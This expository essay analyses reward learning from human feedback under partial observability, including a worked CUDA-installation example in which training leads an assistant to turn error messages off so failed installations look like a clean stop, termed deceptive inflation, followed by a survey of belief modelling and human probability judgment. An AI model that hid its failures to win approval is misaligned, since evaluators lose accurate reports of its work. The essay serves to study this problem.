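We can work out how suspicious the evaluator would have to be to prevent this. The two ways of installing CUDA are equally likely to succeed, and success looks the same either way, so only failures matter. A failure looks like 1 − p_H(5 + r) with errors off and −4 with errors on. Hiding therefore looks better whenever

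p_H < 5 / (5 + r)

If r is 1, the threshold is 5/6, so the assistant will hide failures unless the evaluator is at least 83% sure that a drivers-only log conceals one. The threshold falls to 50% if r is 5 and to 25% if r is 15. The chance of success doesn't affect the threshold, as long as failure is possible. Lang and colleagues also trained simulated assistants with many combinations of r and p_H, and the assistants switched policy exactly where the formula predicts.

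If an assistant always tries to install CUDA with error messages turned off, a log that shows only the drivers always means the CUDA installation failed. An evaluator who knew this would set p_H to 1. Lang and colleagues prove that J_obs equals J if the evaluator knows the assistant's policy and the environment and reasons perfectly about both, a condition they consider unrealistic. The threshold is a problem because the evaluator's beliefs stay the same while training changes the assistant's behaviour.

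Greater suspicion can also do harm. Suppose the chance of success is only 10%, so that stopping is the best policy, and p_H is 0.9. Stopping still has a true return of 1, but it now looks like −4.4 because the evaluator suspects a hidden failure. For trying to install CUDA with errors on, both the true and apparent returns are −2.5, so this option looks best to the evaluator. The assistant therefore attempts an installation that will probably fail, and the only advantage is that the evaluator can see from the log that nothing was hidden.

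When the chance of success is above zero but below a third, the standard method never leads to stopping, whatever the level of suspicion. Stopping always produces the drivers-only log. Trying with errors off produces the same log when it fails, but it sometimes succeeds, so it always looks better.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues name these two failures and define them using two kinds of error. The *overestimation error* of a trajectory is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it doesn't. The *underestimation error* is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs, or zero if it doesn't. A policy's overestimation and underestimation errors are the averages of these errors over the trajectories it produces.

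A policy shows *deceptive inflation* relative to another if it has both a higher overestimation error and a higher J_obs, meaning it looks better. With a 50% chance of success and p_H at 0.5, turning errors off raises the overestimation error from 0 to 1.5.

A policy shows *overjustification* relative to another if both its underestimation error and its true return are lower. Attempting the installation with a 10% chance of success reduces the underestimation error from 5.4 to 0 and the true return from 1 to −2.5. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work in detail. The supervisor ends up better informed, but they have no time left to discuss what to do next.

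Their Theorem 4.5 assumes that each trajectory always produces the same observation. Under this assumption, a policy that is optimal according to J_obs but not J must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to a policy that is optimal according to J but not J_obs.

The proof starts from the fact that, for any trajectory, G_obs − G equals the overestimation error minus the underestimation error. Averaging over a policy's trajectories gives

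J_obs − J = average overestimation − average underestimation

The policy that the standard method chooses has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly optimal policy, so the left side is larger for the chosen policy. The right side must be larger too, which means that the chosen policy leads to more overestimation, less underestimation, or both.

*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates this result as a limit on how highly a bad policy can be rated. A worse policy can look optimal only if the evaluator's mistakes favour it by at least as much as it loses in true return. In the example with a 50% chance of success, turning errors off loses 0.5 in true return and gains 1.5 from the evaluator's mistake.

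Each trajectory must always produce the same observation because of how the standard method converts choice frequencies into gaps. If the same trajectory could produce several different logs, the choice frequencies would be averaged over what the evaluator might have seen. The Boltzmann rule is nonlinear, so converting an average frequency into a gap doesn't give the average gap, and the learner would infer something other than G_obs.

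The proof is little more than bookkeeping, so much of the theorem's interest lies in whether its two categories are named accurately. For deceptive inflation, Lang and colleagues rely on the definition of deception by Park and colleagues (2024), which is systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. This definition doesn't require intent, so an assistant that has merely learned which commands earn approval can be deceptive.

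Overestimation also doesn't by itself show that training has gone wrong. In one of the paper's smaller examples, the standard method chooses the best available policy even though that policy looks better than it is. In another, it chooses an inferior policy whose quality is underestimated. Both failures are defined by comparison with the optimal policy, so to identify either one, an auditor would need to know what the assistant should have done.

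### Trusting and sceptical evaluators

In a second example, silence in the log has the opposite meaning. The assistant has installed the programming language Python and can also install NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default, the log records only errors, so a successful installation looks the same as no installation. A "verbose" option also records success, but the evaluator dislikes the long log it produces. Success is worth 5 with the default log and, if r is 1, 4 with the verbose log. Failure is worth -1 with either. If the chance of success is 50%, the default installation gains 2 on average compared with skipping NumPy, and the verbose one gains 1.5.

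Let p_D be the probability the evaluator gives to a successful installation when the log doesn't mention NumPy. Skipping NumPy looks like a gain of 5p_D. The default installation looks worse whatever p_D is, because at best it produces the same log and at worst it produces an error. The standard method therefore never chooses the default installation, even though it is the best policy. If the evaluator is trusting, with p_D above 0.3, the method skips NumPy because that looks better than the 1.5 from the verbose installation. If the evaluator is sceptical, with p_D below 0.3, it installs NumPy but produces a log they didn't want to read. Lang and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations, except in four cases where the assistant used the verbose option when the theory predicted skipping.

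It isn't always possible to train evaluators to choose in a way that leads to the right policy. Lang and colleagues describe three outcomes, a, b and c, of which c is the best but looks identical to b. The assistant can produce a or b reliably, but its attempts at c occasionally result in a. Whatever the evaluator chooses, the standard method gives b and c the same value, so the assistant never prefers c. If that value is higher than a's, the assistant will choose b, which it can produce more reliably than c. If it is lower, the assistant will choose a.

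### What a learner infers if it knows the beliefs

If the learner knows B, it no longer has to treat a preference for a log as a preference for the trajectory behind it. By the same argument as in the fully observed case, the choice frequencies determine the differences between the expected returns of observations, and so determine B·G up to a constant. The remaining problem is to recover G from B·G.

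Some changes to G have no effect on B·G. For example, raising the value of one trajectory and lowering the value of another may cancel out in every average the evaluator takes. The *kernel* of B, written ker B, is the set of all changes that average to zero under every row of B. The evaluator would make the same choices if G changed in any of these ways.

The learner can rule out some of these changes because Lang and colleagues assume that the return is additive. The matrix Γ turns rewards for states into additive returns for trajectories. The *image* of Γ (im Γ) is the set of all return functions it can produce. The learner can rule out any change to G that lies outside im Γ, because no set of rewards could produce it.

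Theorem 5.2 combines these two facts. A return function G̃ fits all of the evaluator's choices if and only if

G̃ = G + G′ + c

where c is a constant and G′ is in both ker B and im Γ. The *ambiguity* is the set of all such G′, written ker B ∩ im Γ. If it contains only zero, the choices determine G up to a constant, just as they did when the evaluator saw everything. If it contains anything else, no amount of feedback of this kind will reveal which return function is correct.

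How much information is lost through B depends on whether observations are unreliable or identical. In another of the paper's examples, two options are worth −1 and 2. The evaluator gets a noisy view that indicates the right option two thirds of the time, and knows how reliable it is. The evaluator therefore expects returns of 0 and 1 after the two possible observations. A learner that knows B can calculate that noise has shrunk the gap to a third of its size, and so recover the true gap of 3. With more options, noise can still leave ambiguity. For instance, if the evaluator's beliefs after a third observation are an average of their beliefs after two others, the third observation gives the learner no new information.

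When two trajectories always produce the same observation, B has a kernel. The full installation example has eight trajectories but only five logs, so there are eight unknown returns and five averages. Additivity may still supply the missing information, as it does in the NumPy example.

### Why the CUDA example stays ambiguous

Additivity isn't enough to identify the returns in the CUDA example. A successful installation produces the same log with errors on or off, so the evaluator's choices reveal only an average of the two returns. If the evaluator thinks both cases are equally likely, the actual returns of 11 and 11 can't be distinguished from 21 and 1. The alternative returns are also additive, because each kind of success is a separate state and can have its own reward. The drivers-only log similarly leaves open the values of stopping and of a hidden failure.

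A small mistake here can change the best policy. If the chance of success is 50% and r = 1, installing CUDA has a true return of 3.5 with errors on and 3 with errors off. If the learner undervalues success with errors on by x and overvalues success with errors off by x, its estimates are 3.5 − x/2 and 3 + x/2. When x is above 0.5, the assistant will turn errors off, even though the learner has modelled the evaluator's beliefs perfectly and its return function fits every choice.

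Unlike potential shaping, this ambiguity leaves the learner unsure which policy is best, because the evaluator's choices don't contain that information.

Knowing B can lead to a worse choice than ignoring it. Suppose options a and b look identical and are each worth 1, while c looks different and is worth 2. A learner that ignores beliefs gives both a and b their average value of 1 and correctly chooses c. If the evaluator thinks a and b are equally likely, a learner that knows B could settle on values of 5 for a and −3 for b, which fit the feedback because they also average 1, and choose a. Lang and colleagues therefore suggest studying learners that act cautiously when several return functions fit the feedback.

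### Four synthetic tests

To use B in practice, Lang and colleagues change one step of the standard method. The learner proposes a reward for every state, adds the rewards up along each trajectory, and averages the resulting returns according to B. It then predicts the evaluator's choices and adjusts the rewards to make the predictions more accurate. The researchers compared this learner with a standard one in four simulated cases, with r at 1 throughout:

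| Case | Standard learner | Learner that models beliefs | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% chance of success, p_H = 0.5 | Installs with errors off | Installs with errors off | Install with errors on |
| CUDA, 10% chance of success, p_H = 0.9 | Installs with errors on | Stops | Stop |
| NumPy, 50% chance of success, p_D = 0.9 | Skips NumPy | Default installation | Default installation |
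| NumPy, 50% chance of success, p_D = 0.1 | Verbose installation | Default installation | Default installation |

The standard learner never found the best policy, while the learner that modelled beliefs found it in three of the four cases. In each case, each learner reached the same policy in all ten training runs. The theorem predicts the two NumPy results, because the evaluator's choices leave no ambiguity about the return. The first CUDA result shows that such ambiguity can be harmful.

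Lang and colleagues attribute the success in the second CUDA case to luck, because the same ambiguity is present. The result may be a little more robust than that suggests, because with a 10% chance of success, the value of success matters much less. If the evaluator thinks errors are equally likely to be on or off when CUDA installs, turning errors off would look better than stopping only if the learner overvalued success with errors off by more than 44 points, rather than half a point. Undervaluing stopping by more than 3.5 points would have the same effect. The feedback doesn't rule out mistakes this large.

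The evaluator in these tests was simulated and followed the Boltzmann rule exactly, and the learner was given the evaluator's exact choice probabilities and true belief matrix. The results show that the method works when its assumptions hold, but they provide no evidence about how often they hold.

### The model of the evaluator

Lang and colleagues list three unrealistic assumptions about the evaluator. One is Boltzmann-rational choice. They call this assumption optimistic because they expect real evaluators to cause problems at least as bad. That expectation is plausible for the standard method, which already fails when the evaluator's only flaws are random errors and limited information. It is less reassuring for a learner that models beliefs, because it relies on the Boltzmann rule to work out the gaps.

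They also assume that the evaluator calculates an exact expected return. Suppose r is 15 and the evaluator thinks there is a 40% chance that a drivers-only log hides a failure. The expected return is −7, so the evaluator should like this log less than one with an error. But an evaluator in a hurry might assume the most likely story, that the assistant stopped, and treat the log as worth 1. If a learner knew the evaluator's beliefs and had the right value for stopping, but assumed the evaluator had taken an average, it would conclude that the evaluator didn't mind hidden failures at all.

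Even a correct belief matrix would describe only one evaluator, since beliefs differ from person to person. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in B cause only small errors in G when there is no ambiguity, but they leave out assistants that report on their own work and assume that what the evaluator sees depends only on the state of the environment.

A later paper, *RLHS* (2025), argues that feedback can lead training astray whenever evaluators are very uncertain about what has happened or what will happen next. The belief matrix can represent both kinds of uncertainty if trajectories extend far enough into the future, but its rows must then include the evaluator's predictions. Another later paper, *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, considers a learner that can't see the states itself and has to infer them using an imperfect model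 of the environment. More human comparisons reduce part of the learner's error, but the part caused by the imperfect model remains.

Lang and Forré propose a way to avoid specifying B when an obstructed view is the only problem. They point out that the standard method trains its scoring function on full trajectories, even though the evaluator saw less when giving approval. They suggest training the function only on what the evaluator saw, then applying it to full trajectories. This relies on the function interpreting the observations as the evaluator does, and on what it learns from them carrying over to full trajectories, which they present as a theoretical possibility.

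Li and colleagues object that belief models written by hand don't carry over to open-ended tasks, such as when a language model uses tools and converses freely. They instead train a second model to read the first model's whole trajectory and point out deception, and they penalise the first model when a separate verifier confirms the claim. This reduced deception in their experiments with small language models. The method also avoids having to model the evaluator's beliefs, but only if the verifier is reliable enough.

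Lang and colleagues' third assumption is that the evaluator has beliefs about full trajectories at all. They expect that in a complex environment, people form beliefs only about simpler representations or features of what happened. In the CUDA example, two numbers, p_H and p_W, determine all 40 entries of the belief matrix, but the real logs they have in mind could contain thousands of lines.

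## Why can beliefs over full trajectories not be written down for large environments?

Ten yes-or-no facts about a computer, such as whether a driver is installed or whether error messages are on, give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states. Over twenty time steps, there are 1,024²⁰ = 2²⁰⁰ possible state sequences, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰. The belief matrix has a column for each sequence, so writing down what a person believes after one observation takes that many probabilities. If the log records three of the ten facts at each step, there are also 2⁶⁰ possible logs, or about 10¹⁸, and each needs its own row.

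Ruling out impossible trajectories still leaves too many to write down. If at most one fact can change at each step, every state has 11 possible successors, including itself, and there are 1,024 × 11¹⁹ trajectories, or about 6 × 10²². A computer writing a billion probabilities a second would need about two million years for a single row.

Lang and Forré call it unrealistic that people form beliefs over full trajectories, and prohibitive for anyone else to specify them. An observer would have to find out what a given person believes, store that belief, and update it as new evidence came in. Solving one of these problems may not help with the other two.

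### Storing a belief

A rule can describe a belief in far less room than a table. For example, suppose someone thinks that every fact is equally likely to be true or false at every step, whatever happens at the other steps. The rule "every sequence has probability 1/2²⁰⁰" describes their whole belief.

A more realistic way to save space is to make the *Markov assumption* that the next state depends only on the current one. The observer then needs a starting probability for each state, about a million probabilities of moving from one state to another (1,024 × 1,024), and a table of how likely each state is to produce each observation. From these, the observer can compute any entry of the belief matrix with Bayes' rule, so an ordinary computer could store the belief.

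But this works only if the person reasons the same way. Evaluators usually don't know which policy an assistant follows, and if they think it hid one error, they may expect it to hide the next. Their predictions then depend on more than the current state. Lang and colleagues point out that even a model of a perfectly rational evaluator has to include how likely the evaluator initially thought each policy was. With two actions in each of 1,024 states, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ policies that always take the same action in a given state, far more than the number of trajectories.

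### Updating a belief

*Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes* (Boyen and Koller, 1998) describes the standard way to update a belief about the current state under the Markov assumption. The update spreads each state's probability over the states that could follow it, then adjusts the results to the new observation by Bayes' rule. If ten yes-or-no facts describe a state, there are 1,024 possible states, and the spreading takes about a million multiplications. With thirty facts, there are about a billion states, and it takes about 10¹⁸ multiplications.

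A *belief network*, or Bayesian network, can describe a large situation compactly by recording which facts directly affect which others, with a table of probabilities for each fact. But Cooper (1990) proved in *The computational complexity of probabilistic inference using Bayesian belief networks* that calculating exact probabilities from such a network is *NP-hard*. This means that a fast method, one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

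We can see why by turning a logic puzzle into a network. Each unknown in the puzzle is a fair coin flip, and a final fact is true if the coins satisfy all the puzzle's conditions and false otherwise. The probability of that fact is above zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so anyone who could always calculate such probabilities quickly could quickly tell whether any puzzle of this kind has a solution.

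Deciding how to act on partial information seems to be even harder. If the decision-maker always sees the state, long-established methods find the best policy quickly. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) showed in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that the problem is *PSPACE-complete* if the decision-maker sees only part of the state. PSPACE-complete problems are among the hardest that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. They also showed that unlimited preparation probably wouldn't help, because carrying out the best policy would still take too much time or memory. Considering only policies with short descriptions makes the problem easier, but *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that it is still at least as hard as any problem in NP. *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*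 shows that no algorithm can solve every case if the number of steps is unlimited.

### What these results imply about people

If a computer can simulate whatever a brain calculates, these limits apply to people too. Nobody could then work out exact probabilities in every situation a belief network can describe, or always act optimally on partial information. This counts against methods that infer values by treating a person's actions as the best possible plan under uncertainty. It matters less for an evaluator who compares two videos, since they have to judge what happened but not plan.

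The results don't show that people lack beliefs about full trajectories. Cooper's theorem is about correct probabilities, but a person's row of the belief matrix can contain any probabilities that add up to 1. The person who treats every fact as a coin flip has a belief about all 2²⁰⁰ sequences without calculating anything. The theorem also concerns the worst case over all networks. Exact methods are much faster for some kinds of network, as *A combination of exact algorithms for inference on Bayesian belief networks* explains, and everyday situations may well be of these kinds.

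Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij argue in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* that approximating Bayesian inference can be just as hard as doing it exactly. They are responding to psychologists who model people as Bayesian reasoners and often defend these models by saying that people only approximate the right answer. When the task is to find the most probable explanation of some evidence, it is NP-hard to find an explanation that is nearly as probable as the best one, or even one whose probability exceeds a fixed threshold, however low. Kwisthout (2016) notes in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* that sampling doesn't avoid the problem in general.

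Approximate methods often run fast in practice. Kwisthout and colleagues argue that they do so in easy situations, for instance when the connections in the network are not too tangled. Anyone who claims that people reason by Bayes' rule should therefore say in which situations they can. Another defence is that people merely behave "as if" they had done the calculation. Van Rooij, Wright, Kwisthout and Wareham examined five meanings of this phrase and concluded that none of them avoids the difficulty.

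### Finding out what a person believes

Even with unlimited storage and computation, the observer would still need to know what this particular person believes. Asking them would not work, because they would have to report 2²⁰⁰ − 1 independent probabilities for each observation. If they spread their belief evenly, each probability would be about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹.

People's choices reveal far too little to determine their beliefs over trajectories. Even an observer who already knew the return function would learn at most one number per observation, its expected return, and countless different assignments of probabilities to trajectories would give the same number. Lang and colleagues mention the possibility of learning a model that generates the trajectories a person might have in mind. Such a model could be compact, but training it would still require evidence of what people believe.

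### Additive returns need only expected counts

If the return is additive, the observer can do without nearly all of these probabilities. Let n_s be the number of times that state s occurs in a trajectory, with later occurrences counting for less if there is discounting. These counts are the entries of the matrix Γ, and the return is the sum of each state's count times its reward. Because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages,

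E[G | o] = Σ_s E[n_s | o] · R(s)

In matrix notation, this is B·G = B·(Γ·R) = (B·Γ)·R. The table BΓ has a row for each observation and a column for each state. In the example, each row has 1,024 expected counts instead of 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ probabilities.

The observer loses nothing by keeping only the counts. Two people with the same expected counts would expect the same returns under every reward function, even if they disagreed about the order of events. The ambiguity is also unchanged, because it consists of exactly the returns ΓR for which BΓR is zero.

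If rewards depend on transitions instead of states, the table needs a column for each pair of successive states, about a million in all, and more if rewards also depend on actions. Lang and Forré treat this as a special case of their theory, where each transition is a feature whose strength is the discounted number of times it occurs.

Expected counts help less with the other two problems. Each count is a sum of probabilities, one for every time step, and Cooper proved that probabilities like these are hard to calculate. The person may also have no opinion about how often each of 1,024 states occurred. The number of states still doubles with every additional fact, so thirty facts would need about a billion counts.

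### Why other returns can need the whole belief

Suppose two evaluators watch a clip with two moments and can't see whether the robot hand is holding the ball at either one. Anna thinks the hand holds the ball at both moments or at neither. Ben is sure it holds the ball at exactly one.

| What happened | Anna's belief | Ben's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Held the ball at both moments | 50% | 0% |
| Held it only at the first | 0% | 50% |
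| Held it only at the second | 0% | 50% |
| Never held it | 50% | 0% |

Anna and Ben both expect the hand to have held the ball for one moment out of two. If each moment of holding is worth 1 point, both expect a return of 1. But if holding the ball throughout is worth 10 points and anything else is worth nothing, Anna expects 5 and Ben expects 0. They agree on the expected counts and on the probability for each moment, and differ only in how they think holding the ball at one moment relates to holding it at the other.

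In the worst case, every entry of the belief matrix matters. If two beliefs assign different probabilities to even one trajectory, a return function that gives 1 to that trajectory and 0 to all others has a different expected value under each belief. An observer who knew the return function G could store just its expected value for each observation, but an observer trying to infer G doesn't know in advance which entries will matter, unless they restrict the return functions they consider.

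### Factored beliefs

Robots and game-playing programs must also track things they can't see, and researchers have developed several approximations for them. Boyen and Koller's method stores separate beliefs about separate groups of facts. If each of the ten facts has its own group, ten probabilities replace the 1,024 for the current state.

Boyen and Koller show that keeping a separate belief about each fact is usually not exact, even when the facts have little to do with each other. In their example, the facts start out independent and have only a few direct connections, but every fact depends on every other by the third time step, or by the second if there is also an observation. Their method therefore updates the belief, replaces the result with the nearest belief that treats the facts separately, and continues from there.

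Keeping a separate belief about each group loses the connections between groups. Suppose someone thinks an installation is equally likely to have failed with error messages off or succeeded with them on. Separate beliefs give failure a 50% chance and "messages off" a 50% chance. Multiplying these reduces the chance of a hidden failure from 50% to 25% and gives a 25% chance to a visible failure, which the person had ruled out.

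Boyen and Koller prove that, under certain conditions, repeating such errors at every step doesn't make the belief useless. They measure error by relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Random changes in the world shrink the existing error, multiplying it at each step by at most 1 − γ, where γ measures how much the possible futures of any two states overlap. If γ is 0.1 and each simplification adds at most 0.01, the error stays below 0.01/0.1 = 0.1 on average, however long the process runs. On two practical networks, the method was orders of magnitude faster than exact updating and only slightly less accurate.

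The guarantee gives no bound on the error if γ is zero, and γ is zero whenever two states can never lead to the same next state, for example when a failed installation always stays failed and a successful one always stays successful. Boyen and Koller's result also covers only beliefs about the current state. A return depends on the whole trajectory, so mistakes about early steps still affect it at the end.

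### Samples

A *particle filter* represents a belief by a collection of sample states. In *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs*, Silver and Veness (2010) update the belief by picking a sample at random and running it through a simulator. They keep the resulting state if the simulated observation matches the real one, and repeat this until the new collection is full. Their program played well at versions of Battleship with about 10¹⁸ states and Pac-Man with about 10⁵⁶, which are too many for exact updating.

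An observer could do the same with full trajectories by drawing them from the person's belief and averaging their returns. If the returns have a standard deviation of 5, the average of 10,000 independent samples is typically off by about 0.05, whether there are a thousand possible trajectories or 10⁶⁰. Because each sample is a whole trajectory, it preserves the connections between moments, and the return doesn't have to be a sum of per-step rewards.

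Samples represent unlikely events poorly. If a person gives a disaster a probability of 1 in 1,000, a collection of 100 samples will miss it entirely about 90% of the time. If the disaster's return is −10,000, the observer has overlooked something that lowers the person's expected return by about 10. Over many steps, a particle filter can also lose every sample that resembles the true state, and Silver and Veness guard against this by adding random variations. Their simulator reproduces the rules of a game, whereas an observer would need one that reproduces the person's beliefs, including the mistaken ones.

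### Compressed beliefs

*Finding Approximate POMDP Solutions Through Belief Compression* (Roy, Gordon and Thrun, 2005) relies on the fact that most possible beliefs never occur. The robot in the paper, Pearl, had to find its way around a retirement home. The map has about 200,000 grid squares, so a belief about Pearl's position could need a separate probability for each. In practice, the probability is usually concentrated in one or a few places, and a handful of numbers can describe where those places are and how spread out the probability is around them.

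The method collects a sample of beliefs that the robot has while moving around, then looks for a small set of numbers from which it can approximately reconstruct them. Roy and colleagues adapted principal components analysis, a standard statistical technique, to do this for probabilities. The robot then plans with these numbers. Beliefs unlike those in the sample may be badly distorted, but Roy and colleagues accept this because such beliefs are too rare to affect the robot's performance much.

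Rare beliefs may be the important ones for an observer of people. If evaluators usually understand what an assistant did, a compression based on their usual beliefs could leave out the misunderstanding that explains a strange choice. The observer would also need a sample of people's full beliefs to build the compression.

How well compression works depends on what it preserves. *On the Linear Belief Compression of POMDPs* (Wang, Crook and colleagues, 2015) analysed three existing methods, found critical deficiencies in each, and proposed a fourth. The table of expected counts is also a linear compression, since each of its rows is a row of B multiplied by Γ, and it is exact for every additive return.

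### Beliefs that were never about trajectories

All these methods assume that there is a full belief to approximate. We could in principle measure each method's error, and usually reduce it by using more groups, samples or dimensions. But an evaluator may not have a full belief. For example, they might read a long log and think there is an 80% chance that the program works, without ever dividing that 80% among the vast number of trajectories consistent with a working program. Any division that adds up to 80% fits what they think, so no particular division is the right target for an approximation.

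Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham argue for a similar distinction in psychology. When a theory implies that the mind computes something intractable, many researchers keep the theory and add that people use shortcuts. Van Rooij and colleagues recommend changing the theory of what the mind computes. Lang and Forré make this kind of change when they replace probabilities over trajectories with a belief about the strength of each feature. The size of the belief matrix is a good reason to look for such a replacement, but it doesn't show whether people think in features. If the evaluator's only belief is "80% likely to work", an observer who fills in the remaining probabilities is inventing beliefs and may use them to explain the evaluator's choices.

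## Do people hold beliefs about abstractions rather than full trajectories?

Psychologists have looked for beliefs that omit most details, such as the evaluator's "80% likely to work", by studying how people plan and asking them to estimate probabilities.

### Planning with part of the picture

Mark Ho and colleagues argue in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (2021) that people first build a simplified picture of a problem, called a *construal*, which leaves out some objects. They then plan as if those objects didn't exist. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* gives the example of a driver who wants to overtake a slow car. A construal containing only the slow car could lead to a crash with a car in the passing lane, so that car is worth including too.

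The theory treats the choice of construal c as a trade-off:

V(c) = U(c) − C(c)

C(c) is the effort of keeping the construal in mind. U(c) is what the person would get in the real situation from the plan that would be best if the construal were accurate.

Suppose the best route through a maze takes 10 steps, and keeping one obstacle in mind takes as much effort as one step. Overlooking obstacle A adds 6 steps of backtracking, overlooking B adds half a step on average, and overlooking C adds nothing.

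| Obstacles in mind | Steps walked | Effort | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5 | 0 | 16.5 |
| A | 10.5 | 1 | 11.5 |
| A and B | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| A, B and C | 10 | 3 | 13 |

The best construal contains only A, even though a person who also considered B would find a slightly shorter route.

Ho and colleagues preregistered their predictions and tested the theory on people solving mazes. The model explained which obstacles people were aware of and could recall. This is good evidence that people leave out much of what doesn't affect their plan, although awareness and memory are only indirect signs of what someone used while planning. These early studies also used simple grids, which are easy to control but much simpler than an evaluator's log.

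Someone who plans around A alone acts as though B weren't there, though they would probably acknowledge B if we pointed it out. The belief that guides a person's plan can therefore differ from the one they would report, and an observer needs to know the guiding belief to explain their choices.

People also simplify long tasks by dividing them into parts. *Resource-rational Task Decomposition to Minimize Planning Costs* (2020) describes someone who has to visit a café and a post office. They choose which places to treat as subgoals, then the order in which to visit them, and then the turns to take on the way to each. A route with eight steps and three options at each step has 3⁸ = 6,561 possibilities. Fixing a halfway point and planning each half separately leaves 2 × 3⁴ = 162. A badly placed halfway point reduces planning by the same amount but makes the walk longer.

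Correa, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, analysed this trade-off in 11,117 planning tasks, each a network of connected places. They found that it justifies several rules of thumb that others had proposed for choosing subgoals. In their study of 806 people on 30 randomly chosen networks, this account fitted people's subgoals better than two rival theories did. Someone who has planned only as far as "café, then post office" has a definite belief about the trip that doesn't yet include any streets.

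### Out of sight, out of mind

Evidence from probability estimates goes back further. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied how people use diagrams that sort everything that could go wrong under a few headings. Their example was a car that fails to start. Some students saw a full diagram with six causes and a seventh heading, "all other problems". Others saw a diagram with three of the causes missing. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 failures came under each heading. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the average answers:

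| Cause | Full diagram (93 people) | First short diagram (29 people) | Second short diagram (26 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | – |
| Starting system | 19.5 | – | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | – |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | – | 34.3 |
| Engine | 7.6 | 11.6 | – |
| Mischief | 5.1 | – | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |

On the first short diagram, "all other problems" includes mischief and failures of the starting and ignition systems. If people had counted these under "all other problems", their answer for that category would have been 46.8 instead of 14.0. On the second short diagram, it would have been 61.1 instead of 22.7. In a follow-up, people who saw a short diagram also thought the car was less likely to fail at all. The original study also found that a cause seemed more important when the diagram showed it as two separate branches.

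Experience only partly helps. Mechanics with about 15 years of experience gave "all other problems" 21.5 on the first short diagram, while the answers of mechanics who saw the full diagram implied 44.1. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, but still didn't fully adjust for the missing causes.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations: people don't think of the causes missing from the diagram, they are unsure which faults belong under which heading, or they trust the diagram to list everything important. If they trust the diagram, their answers may be reasonable, because the diagram is part of what they observe and the belief matrix allows different beliefs after different diagrams. The mechanics' answers are harder to explain this way, because mechanics shouldn't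 need a diagram to know how often ignition systems fail.

Estimates of causes of death show a similar effect without any diagram. Slovic and colleagues report an experiment by Fischhoff and MacGregor in which four groups judged how deadly various conditions were. One group estimated how many of every 100,000 people who have a heart attack die of it, and their average answer was 13,011. Another estimated how many people survive for each one who dies. Their answers imply 131 deaths per 100,000, about a hundredth of the first group's estimate. The true figure was 16,250. An observer asking what these people believed about heart attacks would get very different answers depending on the wording of the question.

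### Probabilities for descriptions

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler concluded in *Support Theory* (1994) that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. Each description has some amount of *support*, written s, which reflects how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Suppose "an accident" has a support of 2 as an explanation of someone's death, and "a disease" has 3. The judged probability of an accident is then 2/5, or 40%. If we replace "an accident" with "a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident", the event is the same, but the examples bring more evidence to mind. If this raises the support to 3, the probability rises to 50%. Listing particular diseases would lower the judged probability of an accident again.

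One of Tversky and Koehler's experiments addressed the worry that people treat a listed possibility as a hint. Each participant looked at the final digit of their own phone number and guessed what share of couples have exactly that number of children. Nobody could reasonably take a phone number as a hint, but the estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

The formula also predicts that the probabilities people give to a statement and its opposite will always add up to 100%, as 2/5 and 3/5 do. An observer who asks only how likely something is to be true and how likely it is to be false will therefore miss the inconsistency, which appears only when the observer divides one side into parts.

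### Beliefs that match no row

Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that a person who died last year died of natural causes. Each trajectory here is a full life history. As with the program that is 80% likely to work, this belief could summarize any of countless rows of the belief matrix, including some that put all of the 60% on heart disease and others that put none of it there.

Now suppose we ask about the parts separately, and the person gives 30% to heart disease, 25% to cancer and 25% to all other natural causes, which add up to 80%. Every death from natural causes belongs to exactly one of these parts, so in any row the total for the parts must equal the probability of the whole. No row can give 60% to the whole and 80% to the parts, so these beliefs can't summarise a belief over trajectories.

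A false belief can still match a row. In a study that Slovic and colleagues describe, people estimated that accidents and diseases each caused about 89,000 deaths per year in the United States. Diseases actually killed about 15 times as many people as accidents, but many rows make the two causes of death equally likely.

People whose answers are inconsistent may also have consistent beliefs that they report inaccurately. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) proposes that people estimate a probability by recalling examples, and that they misread some of them at random. If the true share of examples is P and they misread each one with probability d, the average answer is

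P(1 − d) + (1 − P)d = (1 − 2d)P + d

Every answer includes an extra d, so the answers for three parts include 3d in total, while the answer for the whole includes only one. With d at 0.1, the person above could believe natural causes have a 62.5% probability, divided into 25%, 18.75% and 18.75%. Their average answers would then be 60% for the whole and 30%, 25% and 25% for the parts. This theory also predicts that answers for an event and its opposite will add up to 100% on average. An observer who knew d could correct for the noise and recover a belief that does match a row.

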